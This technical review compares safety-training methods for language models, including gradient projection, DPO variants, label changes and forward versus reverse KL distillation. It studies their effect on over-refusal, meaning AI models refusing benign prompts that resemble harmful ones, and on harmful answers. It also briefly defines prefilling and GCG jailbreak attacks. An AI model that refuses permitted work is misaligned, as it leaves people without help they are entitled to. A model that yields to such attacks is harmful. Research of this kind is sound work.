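Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models still refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones after training on correct labels. They used supervised fine-tuning throughout, which raises the log-probability of one target response per prompt and is equivalent to minimising forward KL from the training data.

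For a benign prompt x, they define a refusal margin:

m = log π(refusal|x) − log π(helpful answer|x)

Suppose the model takes one small step of gradient descent on harmful prompts alone, with learning rate η. Write ḡ for the average gradient of the loss on those prompts. Write g_ref for the gradient that x would give if its target were a refusal, and g_help for the gradient it gives with its helpful target. To first order,

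change in m = η⟨g_ref − g_help, ḡ⟩

The margin therefore rises if the harmful prompts' gradient overlaps more with g_ref than with g_help. This is plausible because refusals are worded alike. Chen and colleagues took 200 gradients of each kind and measured the share of their total squared length in the ten main directions. It was 78% for harmful prompts with refusals, 57% for benign prompts with the same refusals, and 29% for the same benign prompts with helpful answers. Gradients that share a few directions add up over many examples, while more varied ones partly cancel.

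The paper's main proposition splits the inner product into a part A inside the ten main directions, which the paper calls the refusal subspace, and a part R outside them. If A is greater than |R|, a small enough step on harmful prompts raises the margin. This follows from the formula above, so the argument depends on how often the condition holds. On held-out prompts, across three models and five epochs of training, the condition held for 70% to 84% of benign look-alikes.

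The effect is common, but the formula predicts its size poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual margin changes was only 0.24 to 0.37. The median ratio of A to |R| was only about 1.2, so the part outside the subspace was usually almost as large as the part inside. Chen and colleagues do not claim that shared gradients are the only cause of over-refusal.

They also found that the model partly loses the distinction between harmful prompts and look-alikes as it processes them. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B ranked a random harmful prompt above a random look-alike 86% of the time at layer 13, but only 68% at layer 29 of 32.

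### Removing the shared directions

The GOAL method changes only the gradients from benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. It removes the component of each gradient that lies in the refusal subspace, replacing g_help with g_help − P g_help, where P is the projection onto that subspace.

Deleting part of the signal for helpful answers can reduce over-refusal, because a step towards a helpful answer can also make a refusal to the same prompt more likely. Both are fluent replies on the same subject. Within the refusal subspace, the step raises the log-probability of the refusal in proportion to ⟨P g_ref, P g_help⟩ and that of the helpful answer in proportion to ‖P g_help‖². If the first quantity is larger, this part of the step increases the refusal margin, and deleting it helps. The first quantity was larger for 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes.

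GOAL also adds a contrastive loss, which pushes the final hidden states of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart. The training set had 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary benign prompts and 100 look-alikes. In the table, the first two columns of numbers show refusals of benign prompts, and the last two show unsafe responses to harmful ones. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, and the four other sets combined in the last column have 516 in total.

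| Model and training | OR-Bench, hard subset | XSTest, safe | JailbreakBench | Other harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B, before | 37.8% | 30.2% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned | 41.9% | 19.1% | 4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-7B, GOAL | 29.9% | 8.0% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 73.5% | 20.0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 34.0% | 10.2% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, GOAL | 23.0% | 4.9% | 4% | 1.4% |
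| Qwen3-8B, before | 15.6% | 4.0% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 14.0% | 3.1% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GOAL | 13.9% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.5% |

GOAL reduced over-refusal more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did, with little change in unsafe responses. On Llama-2-7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the reduction. The data also seems to account for most of the drop in refusal margins. Across the three older models that Chen and colleagues tested, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average margin by 0.24 to 0.31, and GOAL's projection lowered it by only another 0.03 to 0.06.

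One of Chen and colleagues' control experiments is hard to explain. They projected out ten random directions instead of the refusal subspace. The model had more than a million trainable parameters, so ten random directions should contain almost none of any gradient, and the result should match ordinary fine-tuning. But Llama-2-7B refused 40% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34% after ordinary fine-tuning, and repeated fine-tuning runs had a standard deviation of less than one point. Something else probably differed between the runs, and it may also have affected the comparison with GOAL.

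### Why DPO may be a poor way to teach refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also study gradients, but they blame the DPO loss. Let u_s be the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for a refusal, and u_h the same ratio for a harmful answer. If each response is a single token, DPO raises the logit of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, both in proportion to

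w = u_h^β / (u_s^β + u_h^β)

When training starts, w is 0.5. Suppose the probability of the harmful answer then falls to a ten-thousandth of its original value while the probability of the refusal doesn't change. With β = 0.5, the value used in their experiments, w drops to 0.01. DPO has almost stopped training on this pair, although the refusal is no more likely than before. The lost probability may have gone to a different harmful answer, as in the likelihood displacement described earlier.

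Their alternative, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), has a separate term for each response:

L = −log π(refusal | prompt and start of harmful answer) − (2/β) log σ(−β log(π(harmful answer)/π_ref(harmful answer)))

The first term trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Its push on the log-probability of the refusal does not fade as u_s grows. The second term, known as negative preference optimization, makes the harmful answer less likely and fades as that answer becomes rare. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that are important for refusing. The weight of a token is

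(π*(token)/π_ref(token))^(1/τ)

where π* is a model already trained with DPO and τ is 5. A token that DPO made 32 times as likely has a weight of 2. After a harmful opening, "cannot" tends to get a high weight.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. A prefilling attack begins the model's reply with the first words of a harmful answer, and GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. "Fine-tuned" means supervised training on refusals that follow a harmful opening, without the second term.

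| Training | Prefilling ASR | GCG ASR | XSTest refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 54.7% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 7.1% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.0% |

Most of the improvement against prefilling appears without the second term. Adding harmful openings to the training examples without changing the loss also made every method more robust to prefilling, though DPO gained less than supervised fine-tuning.

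DOOR combines parts of two losses that Haldar and colleagues derive from divergences, so its advantage over DPO is not evidence that the divergence is unimportant, and could equally be a reason to expect it to matter. The chosen term in the loss for KL(chosen ‖ rejected) is −r, where r is DPO's implicit reward. DOOR's refusal term has the same gradient, apart from scale and the added harmful opening. DOOR's other term is a multiple of the rejected term in the Jensen–Shannon loss.

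### Whether longer training reduces both errors

Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell mostly in the first epoch, but the refusal rate on XSTest was often lowest at the end. With W-DOOR, both rates fell as training went on. They conclude that there is no clear trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing benign ones, and that longer training may help a model distinguish them. Ordinary helpful examples had 80% of the weight in the total loss, so each extra epoch also gave the model more practice at answering.

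However, the XSTest figures may not measure over-refusal, because they may include refusals of unsafe prompts. Zhao and colleagues say they used 350 safe prompts from XSTest, which has only 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. All twelve refusal rates in their main results match a whole number of refusals out of 450, the size of the full set. A rate of 40.7%, which appears twice, is impossible with 250 or 350 prompts.

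If the scores do cover all 450 prompts, a perfect model would score 44.4%, and a falling score could mean that the model was answering more unsafe prompts. The fall in attack success makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the attacks used different prompts. Gemma also scored higher after W-DOOR training (44.0%) than before it (42.2%).

### Changing the responses and pairs but not the loss

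The best evidence that data matter comes from experiments with a fixed loss. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same models on two sets of responses. One set had the original responses from existing datasets. The other had responses that included the reasoning of several language-model agents, which had discussed how to apply a safety policy.

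With the second set, Mistral-7B made fewer errors of both kinds. Its refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 12.4% to 8.2%, and its unsafe responses to real user prompts from WildChat fell from 66.5% to 14%. Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe responses fell from 40.6% to 3.5%, but its over-refusal rose from 2.0% to 6.4%. Better responses can therefore reduce both kinds of error, but they do not always do so.

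Kumarage and colleagues then continued training the Mistral model with the standard DPO loss (β = 0.1) on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. They made the preference pairs in two ways. In the first, they sampled several responses from the model and had a safety classifier choose the best and the worst. This worked badly because the chosen and rejected responses followed the policy almost equally well. In the second, an "ear-whisperer" model added a false belief to the prompt before the model wrote the rejected response, so that the reasoning in that response clearly broke the policy.

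After DPO on the ear-whisperer pairs, over-refusal on safe XSTest prompts rose from 8.2% to 19.3%, while unsafe responses on WildChat fell from 14% to 5.8%. With the sampled pairs, safety reached 100%, but the model refused up to 48.2% of the safe XSTest prompts.

A likely explanation is that the sampled responses differed mainly in how cautious they were, so DPO rewarded caution itself. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and Kumarage and colleagues give few details of the run with sampled pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of similar responses, they found the opposite effect, a sharp fall in refusals of harmful prompts. DPO seems to be unpredictable when the two responses in a pair are similar. Fu and colleagues found that the mix of training data had a large effect on refusal rates even without preference pairs.

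*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the labels on a single dataset. In each pair, one response is marked as more helpful, and both have safety labels. SafeDPO keeps the pair if the more helpful response is safe, swaps the preference if only the other response is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It then applies the DPO loss, with an added margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. The table shows the results on XSTest.

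| Training pairs | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts given a harmful response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness preferences | 0% | 85.5% |
| Helpfulness preferences, without pairs that prefer an unsafe response | 0.4% | 73.5% |
| Harmlessness preferences | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 0% |

The first three rows use ordinary DPO from the same starting model, so the difference comes from the preference pairs. The extra margin probably does not explain SafeDPO's result either. SafeDPO still had a high rate of safe responses on the main test set with the margin set to zero, and adding the margin to ordinary DPO did not make its responses similarly safe.

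SafeDPO also provides indirect evidence for shared gradients. In its theory, the best model has the same form as DPO's, except that unsafe responses have zero probability. If every plausible response to a benign prompt is safe, this model should respond to that prompt just as the best model for the helpfulness preferences would. Training on those preferences produced no over-refusal, yet SafeDPO refused 12.4% of safe prompts. The strict ban on unsafe responses does not by itself affect prompts whose plausible responses are all safe, although Kim and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to it. Unless the safety labels were wrong, the extra refusals must have spread from training on other prompts, and shared gradients would cause that.

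These label changes mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. They show that data can move a model a long way between answering everything and refusing too much, but they do not show that data alone can remove the trade-off.

### Comparing whole training methods

Comparisons between preference-training methods are another possible source of evidence about the divergence. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained one LLaMA-7B model separately with PPO, ORPO, DPO and KTO on the same mixture of general and safety data. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm used in RLHF. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference model. The table gives error rates on prompts from outside the training datasets, at a low sampling temperature.

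| Method | Ordinary prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered, BeaverTails | Harmful prompts answered, DataAdvisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 1.2% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 0.8% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 0.9% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 2.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The methods differ greatly in under-refusal, but the divergence is only one of several possible causes. PPO and DPO both use a reverse KL penalty, yet PPO learns from its own responses, scored by a reward model, while DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses. The learning rate was ten times higher for PPO than for DPO and KTO, and β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO. The over-refusal figures are uninformative because the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, not ones that resemble harmful requests.

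Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's penalty to keep the KL divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that value. The data and the type of divergence stayed the same, so the strength of the penalty affected over-refusal by itself. This shows that data are not the only influence, though it does not show that the type of divergence matters.

### Why shared gradients could make the divergence matter more

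The main reply to this view is that a divergence affects training through these same gradients. In losses that compare chosen and rejected responses, each response contributes the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by a weight. The data and the model determine the gradient's direction, and the loss determines the weight.

Chen and colleagues showed that changing the weight of training examples, without changing the examples themselves, can affect both over-refusal and under-refusal. When they halved the weight of harmful prompts in ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, refusals on OKTest, another set of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell from 7.7% to 3.3%, but unsafe responses on JailbreakBench rose from 4% to 14%. A divergence that gave less weight to harmful prompts would plausibly have a similar effect.

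The two-prompt example from the previous section shows how sharing and weighting interact. The reference model refuses a harmful prompt and a benign one 1% of the time each, while the partly trained model refuses the harmful prompt 50% of the time and the benign one 20%. If any push on the log-odds of refusing one prompt also moves the other's log-odds in the same direction by a fraction κ of that push, the net push on the harmful prompt is its own push towards refusing minus κ times the benign prompt's push towards answering. A negative figure in the table means that training makes the model comply with the harmful prompt more often.

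| Divergence | No sharing | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hellinger | 0.26 | −4.61 | −7.86 |
| KL(chosen ‖ rejected) | 0.59 | −1.23 | −2.45 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| Chi-squared | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.27 |
| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Total variation | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Without gradient sharing, all six losses increase refusal on the harmful prompt. At κ = 0.3, three of them decrease it, and at κ = 0.5 only total variation still increases it. All six still reduce over-refusal on the benign prompt. Rescaling a loss or changing the learning rate would not change the direction of these effects. But these results describe a single moment in training with β = 1, and later steps could correct the error on the harmful prompt.

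An experiment that keeps the data fixed and changes only the divergence could test the two views. If data and shared gradients matter much more, over-refusal should differ little between divergences when the models refuse the same share of harmful prompts. Changing the pairs should have a far larger effect, perhaps ten points or more, as it did for Kumarage and colleagues. If the reply is right, over-refusal should still differ clearly between divergences when refusal of harmful prompts is equal. The differences should be largest on the look-alikes whose gradients overlap most with those of harmful prompts, and should shrink when a method such as GOAL reduces that overlap.

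## Do forward and reverse KL shift refusals consistently?

Two research groups have each trained a model to match a teacher, once with forward KL as the loss and once with reverse KL, using the same starting model and data both times. Forward KL led to fewer harmful answers than reverse KL in one study and more in the other. Only one study also reports over-refusal, and the difference in over-refusal between forward and reverse KL is small enough to be chance.

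### Three versions of OPSA on one small model

Fu and colleagues used OPSA, their distillation method, to train three versions of Qwen3-0.6B, one with forward KL, one with reverse KL, and one with the equal mix of both that they use in their main experiments. All three versions had the same 40,000 training prompts and other settings. They trained each version once, for three epochs, and reported the epoch with the best overall safety score, which was the first each time. The table gives error rates in percent.

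| Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 1.08 | 2.83 | 4.42 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful answers | 14.48 | 15.23 | 18.96 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 19.93 | 22.58 | 22.88 |
| XSTest, benign prompts refused | 9.87 | 7.60 | 5.20 |
| WildJailbreak, benign prompts refused | 10.63 | 9.37 | 7.62 |
| Average, harmful answers | 11.83 | 13.55 | 15.42 |
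| Average, over-refusal | 10.25 | 8.49 | 6.41 |

Before training, harmful answers averaged 65.9% and over-refusal averaged 1.7%. All three versions removed most of the harmful answers. The choice of divergence mattered more for over-refusal, which rose by 8.6 points with forward KL and 4.7 points with the mix.

Fu and colleagues conclude that forward KL gives a lower rate of harmful answers but a slightly larger increase in over-refusal. They give the explanation described earlier, that forward KL suppresses harmful responses more aggressively and reverse KL better preserves helpful ones. They prefer the mix of the two because users notice false refusals more than other failures.

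The difference between forward and reverse KL fits this explanation, but the result for the mix does not. If each divergence contributes its own tendency, an equal mix should land between them, as it did in the two-prompt calculation. Instead, the mix gave more harmful answers and fewer over-refusals than either divergence alone. A mix might not land in between in a network with many parameters, but the explanation gives no reason to expect that adding forward KL to reverse KL would make the model more permissive. Fu and colleagues note that reverse KL falls in the middle but do not explain why.

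Chance could easily explain why the mix ranks at one end, since that would happen two times out of three if the three versions differed only by luck. The agreement among the five tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five measure the same three trained models. If one model happened to finish training slightly more likely to refuse, it would do better on every test with harmful prompts and worse on both tests with benign ones.

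The reported models were also still changing. Fu and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate over the three epochs. If the schedule ends at zero, the learning rate after the first epoch was about 84% of its peak.

### The opposite result in multilingual training

Many models refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data, such as Javanese. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026) introduces MSD, a method meant to close this gap. The student sees a harmful request in the target language. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also sees the request in English, with an instruction to reason in English and then answer in the target language.

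They compared three divergences on two models and two sets of harmful prompts, each in ten languages. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Divergence | Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA-3-8B, MultiJail | LLaMA-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 21.68 | 22.08 | 21.21 | 15.82 |
| Forward KL | 12.79 | 9.53 | 2.67 | 3.84 |
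| Jensen–Shannon | 10.85 | 8.02 | 2.38 | 2.62 |
| Reverse KL | 10.04 | 7.62 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

Reverse KL had the lowest rate in every column and forward KL had the highest. Jensen–Shannon was always between them, and was closer to reverse KL in three of the four columns. In the earlier two-prompt calculation, Jensen–Shannon stayed close to forward KL.

Qin and colleagues credit the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, but their results cannot show whether it also increased over-refusal. An appendix mentions refusal rates on benign queries but gives no figures, and the attack tests count every sensible refusal as safe.

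### What could explain the reversal

Both papers use forward KL for KL(teacher ‖ student) and reverse KL for KL(student ‖ teacher), so terminology does not explain the difference in their results. The two experiments differ in almost everything else.

| | Fu and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen-3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct |
| Harmful answers or ASR before training | 53% to 83% | 16% to 22% |
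| Extra information for the teacher | an instruction to refuse (harmful prompts) or to help (benign prompts) | the request in English and an instruction to reason in English |
| Training prompts | harmful and benign | safety-related queries in four languages |
| Weight of each token in the loss | equal | higher where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees |
| Incoherent replies | harmful only if the classifier finds harmful content | always a successful attack |
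| Over-refusal | reported | not reported |

How a study scores incoherent replies could by itself reverse the ranking of forward and reverse KL. Forward KL tends to spread a student's probability over responses the teacher rarely gives, and some of these may be garbled. Fu and colleagues' classifier would usually label a garbled reply harmless, while Qin and colleagues would count it as a successful attack.

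Invalid replies, meaning garbled or irrelevant ones, make up much of the attack success rate for Qwen-3-8B. After training with reverse KL, 61% of its replies to the Swahili prompts in MultiJail were invalid and only 7% were unsafe. Those invalid replies account for about 6 of the 10 points in its average attack success rate across ten languages. The average with forward KL is 2.75 points higher, and 27 more invalid replies per hundred Swahili prompts would be enough to produce that gap. Qin and colleagues don't report invalid and unsafe replies separately for each divergence, but they describe invalid replies from LLaMA-3 as negligible, so the lower rates with reverse KL on that model need another explanation.

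The results may differ because the models started with different refusal rates. For a teacher that refuses 99% of the time, the earlier formulas for the first token give forward KL the stronger push if the student refuses less than about 16% of the time, and reverse KL the stronger push above that. Qwen3-0.6B probably started below that level on many harmful prompts, whereas Qin and colleagues' models were already safe on about 80% of prompts. The formulas would therefore predict an advantage for forward KL with Qwen3-0.6B and for reverse KL with Qin and colleagues' models, although average rates do not show the refusal probability on each prompt.

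The token weights may also have helped reverse KL. Qin and colleagues multiply each token's loss by a measure of the teacher's certainty and by 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token. Suppose the teacher gives a refusal token a probability of 99% at two positions in the same response, while the student gives it 1% at the first and 50% at the second. Without the weights, reverse KL pushes 12.6 times as hard at the second position as at the first. The weights reduce this ratio to 6.4, so the position where the student is further from refusing gets a larger share of the training.

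The weights affected attack success rates about as much as the direction of KL did. Removing them from the reverse KL version raised the rates by 1.1 to 1.5 points, while switching to forward KL with the weights in place raised the rates by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Qin and colleagues do not report forward KL without the weights, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The teachers' confidence may also explain both results. By the log-odds argument, a student trained with reverse KL leans towards whichever behaviour the teacher is more confident in. OPSA's teacher is explicitly told not to refuse benign prompts, which could make it extremely confident in answering them and pull the student towards answering. MSD's training queries all concern safety, so its student gets little pull towards answering. Testing this explanation would require the teachers' probabilities of refusing, which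 neither paper reports.

### Other comparisons of the two directions

*EOPSA* (2026) compares forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon in a similar safety distillation setup, computing each divergence over 512 tokens at every position. Forward KL had the best average results for both safety and reasoning. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding on harmful answers if the safety average mainly reflects such answers, but a single average cannot show how over-refusal and under-refusal each changed.

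*PolicyAlign* (2026) instead chooses reverse KL on theoretical grounds. It argues that a student does not need to cover every acceptable response from the teacher, but must avoid responses that break the safety policy, and reverse KL penalises those more heavily. From this argument, we would expect Qin and colleagues' ranking rather than Fu and colleagues'.

Implementation details can matter as much as the direction of the KL divergence. SafeSteer normally uses the raw probabilities of its 50 safety tokens. When Li and colleagues rescaled those probabilities to sum to one, still with reverse KL, the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 1.48% to 0.21%, but the average general ability score also fell, from 69.2 to 66.1. If a paper reports only "reverse KL", readers can't tell which version it used.

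### How much of the difference is sampling error

Fu and colleagues describe greedy decoding in their main text, but three runs with random sampling at temperature 0.6 in their appendix. The published rates fit the appendix. For example, 1.08% is 13 harmful answers out of 1,200, or three runs over 400 prompts, and a single run could not produce that figure. The earlier point about greedy decoding hiding differences between divergences therefore does not apply to these results. If each kind of response were a single token, students with refusal probabilities of 54.5% and 76.8% would refuse about 57% and 88% of the time at this temperature.

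The other rates fit three runs over the full StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak test sets and the safe half of XSTest. With n prompts and two error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

On XSTest, the model refused 9.87% of prompts with forward KL and 5.20% with the mix. With n = 250, the standard error of the difference is 2.35 points, so the gap of 4.67 points is about two standard errors. The next table repeats the calculation for every test, with gaps in percentage points.

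| Test | Forward–reverse gap | In standard errors | Forward–mix gap | In standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 1.75 | 1.8 | 3.34 | 2.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.75 | 0.3 | 4.48 | 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 2.65 | 2.0 | 2.95 | 2.3 |
| XSTest, safe | 2.27 | 0.9 | 4.67 | 2.0 |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 1.26 | 0.4 | 3.01 | 1.1 |
| Average, harmful answers | 1.72 | 1.6 | 3.59 | 3.1 |
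| Average, over-refusal | 1.76 | 0.9 | 3.84 | 2.1 |

The difference between the models trained with forward KL and with the mix is probably real. The evidence for a difference between the forward and reverse KL models is weak, especially for over-refusal, where the gap is smaller than one standard error.

These figures are conservative because they are calculated as if the second and third runs added no information. If all three runs were independent, each gap would span 1.7 times as many standard errors, but the forward–reverse gap in over-refusal would still be only 1.6 standard errors. The calculation also ignores that every model answered the same prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably reduce the error further, but that requires the results for each prompt.

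Qin and colleagues used 315 prompts from MultiJail and 500 from PKU-SafeRLHF, each in ten languages. If every translation counts as an independent test, their four gaps between forward and reverse KL range from 1.7 to 6.2 standard errors. If all translations of a prompt always had the same outcome, the range would be 0.5 to 2.0. The smallest gap, for LLaMA-3 on MultiJail, is a difference of 20 responses out of 3,150.

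The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate more than the choice between forward and reverse KL. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reverse KL version of Qwen-3-8B had an attack success rate of 7.62% when GPT-4o judged its responses and 4.21% when GPT-5.5 judged the same responses. That 3.4-point difference is larger than the 1.9-point gap between forward and reverse KL on the same test. Changing the judge also changed which of two MSD variants scored better on this model.

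### Variation from one training run to another

Sampling error only accounts for variation in the test prompts and responses. Fu and colleagues used one random seed for all their training runs, so we can't tell how much the result would change if they trained the model again with a different seed.

The comparison of three refusal instructions described earlier gives a rough idea of how sensitive over-refusal is to training conditions. Each data mix had 96 harmful prompts and 96 to 960 benign ones. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate across these mixes, in percentage points. The comparison of divergences used the strongest instruction.

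| Teacher's refusal instruction | XSTest, safe | WildJailbreak, benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 5.7 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| Stronger | 9.8 ± 1.1 | 24.8 ± 15.3 |
| Strongest | 9.3 ± 2.3 | 23.5 ± 18.4 |

With the two stronger instructions, the standard deviation on WildJailbreak's benign prompts is at least five times the 3-point gap between forward KL and the mix, and at least twelve times the gap between forward and reverse KL. On XSTest, the standard deviation with the strongest instruction is about the same as the gap between forward and reverse KL.

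These numbers probably overestimate the random variation in the comparison of divergences, because they come from deliberately different data mixes rather than repeated runs, and from a few hundred prompts instead of 40,000. Still, changing the ratio of benign to harmful prompts can move over-refusal much further than the direction of KL did. This fits the view that data matter more than the choice of divergence, at least for this model.

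Results on one model may not carry over to others, even in the same family. Fu and colleagues also compared OPSA with THINKSAFE, which fine-tunes a model on its own filtered answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA refused 7.6% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts and THINKSAFE refused 24.4%. On Qwen3-1.7B the order reversed, with OPSA refusing 20.8% and THINKSAFE 7.6%. If a gap this large can reverse between two such similar models, a gap of one or two points on the smaller model is a poor guide to other models.

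### How the score's weights choose the winner

Fu and colleagues summarise safety as 100 minus the average of the five error rates. Three of the five tests measure harmful answers, so these make up 60% of the score. Forward KL scores 0.6 points higher than the mix, but the standard error of that difference is about one point, calculated as above.

Fu and colleagues point out that forward KL wins only because of this weighting. The table shows the score recalculated with other weights on the average rate of harmful answers and the remaining weight on the average over-refusal rate.

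| Weight on harmful answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (published) | 88.80 | 88.48 | 88.18 |
| 50% | 88.96 | 88.98 | 89.09 |
| 40% | 89.12 | 89.49 | 89.99 |

Forward KL has the lowest weighted error if harmful answers get more than about 52% of the weight, the mix has the lowest if they get less, and reverse KL never does. The ranking depends so heavily on the weights because the two average error rates add up to almost the same total for each version: 22.1 points for forward KL, 22.0 for reverse KL and 21.8 for the mix.

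The choice of tests can also change which divergence ranks best. Leaving out one of the three harmful sets gives over-refusal and under-refusal equal weight. The mix then ranks best if the omitted set is HarmBench or StrongREJECT, and reverse KL ranks best if it is WildJailbreak. With only five tests and one training run per version, the data can therefore support any of the three divergences as the best.

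Fu and colleagues also used the score to choose which epoch to report. With 60% of the weight on harmful answers, all three versions scored best after the first epoch. A different weighting might have selected a later epoch for some versions, and so changed the reported error rates as well as the ranking of the versions.

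## Do divergences that block more harmful requests also refuse more benign ones?

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar et al.) provides the broadest comparison of divergences in safety training, using each divergence to measure the gap between chosen and rejected responses. The trained models gave harmful answers to between 8.8% and 56.5% of harmful prompts, depending on the divergence. Nobody has published how many benign prompts the same models refuse.

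### Six divergences on two models

Haldar and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models, which had no earlier instruction training, with the losses described earlier for six divergences. They compared these losses with DPO, KTO and BCO. The preference pairs were the compliance–refusal data from their 2025 paper.

Each divergence had three versions. One learned only from the pairs, one learned only from a reward, and a hybrid weighted both equally. The reward came from a small model trained on public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses.

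The reward-only version, f-GRPO, modifies a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a prompt, four in this case, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes each response more or less likely in proportion to

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

with a reverse KL penalty for leaving the reference model. In f-GRPO, responses that score above the group's average take the place of chosen responses in the divergence loss, and those below it take the place of rejected ones.

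The paper sums up safety in a robustness score, the plain average of four numbers:

- the Bhattacharyya distance between safe and harmful prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 100
- 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with GCG strings added
- 100 minus the ASR on SALAD, another set of harmful prompts
- accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech

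The table shows the versions trained only on pairs. ASR is on SALAD, in percent.

| Loss | ASR, 7B | Robustness, 7B | ASR, 1.5B | Robustness, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 78.90 | 37.5 | 62.28 | 27.6 |
| KTO | 68.42 | 46.3 | 65.02 | 37.3 |
| BCO | 44.96 | 59.0 | 35.14 | 55.9 |
| KL(chosen ‖ rejected) | 56.50 | 53.7 | 60.28 | 47.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 53.96 | 57.8 | 37.94 | 61.2 |
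| Total variation | 39.04 | 69.3 | 49.58 | 57.4 |
| Hellinger | 38.70 | 65.2 | 25.66 | 74.8 |
| Chi-squared | 16.24 | 84.0 | 45.52 | 60.9 |
| KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 8.76 | 80.6 | 23.30 | 80.0 |

These gaps are much too large to be sampling error. Every SALAD rate is a multiple of 0.02%, which is consistent with 5,000 responses, and at that sample size the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most one percentage point. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the rates vary between runs.

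### A ranking that changes with model size

Of the six divergences, chi-squared has the highest robustness score at 7B but the fourth highest at 1.5B, where it scores 19 points below KL(rejected ‖ chosen) and 14 below Hellinger. On SALAD, the 7B chi-squared model gave harmful answers to 16% of prompts and the 1.5B model to 46%.

The top and bottom of the ranking changed less between the two sizes. KL(rejected ‖ chosen) came first or second at both, and KL(chosen ‖ rejected) came last of the six at both. The last-place result is awkward for the theory's main method, KLDO, which Haldar and colleagues proposed in 2025, because KLDO estimates KL(chosen ‖ rejected).

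The same table suggests that the divergence alone does not determine ASR. According to the theory, KTO estimates total variation, as the total variation loss does, and BCO estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the Jensen–Shannon loss does. At 7B, however, KTO's ASR was 29 points higher than that of the total variation loss, and BCO's was 9 points lower than that of the Jensen–Shannon loss. Two losses that estimate the same divergence can therefore differ in ASR by more than many pairs that estimate different divergences.

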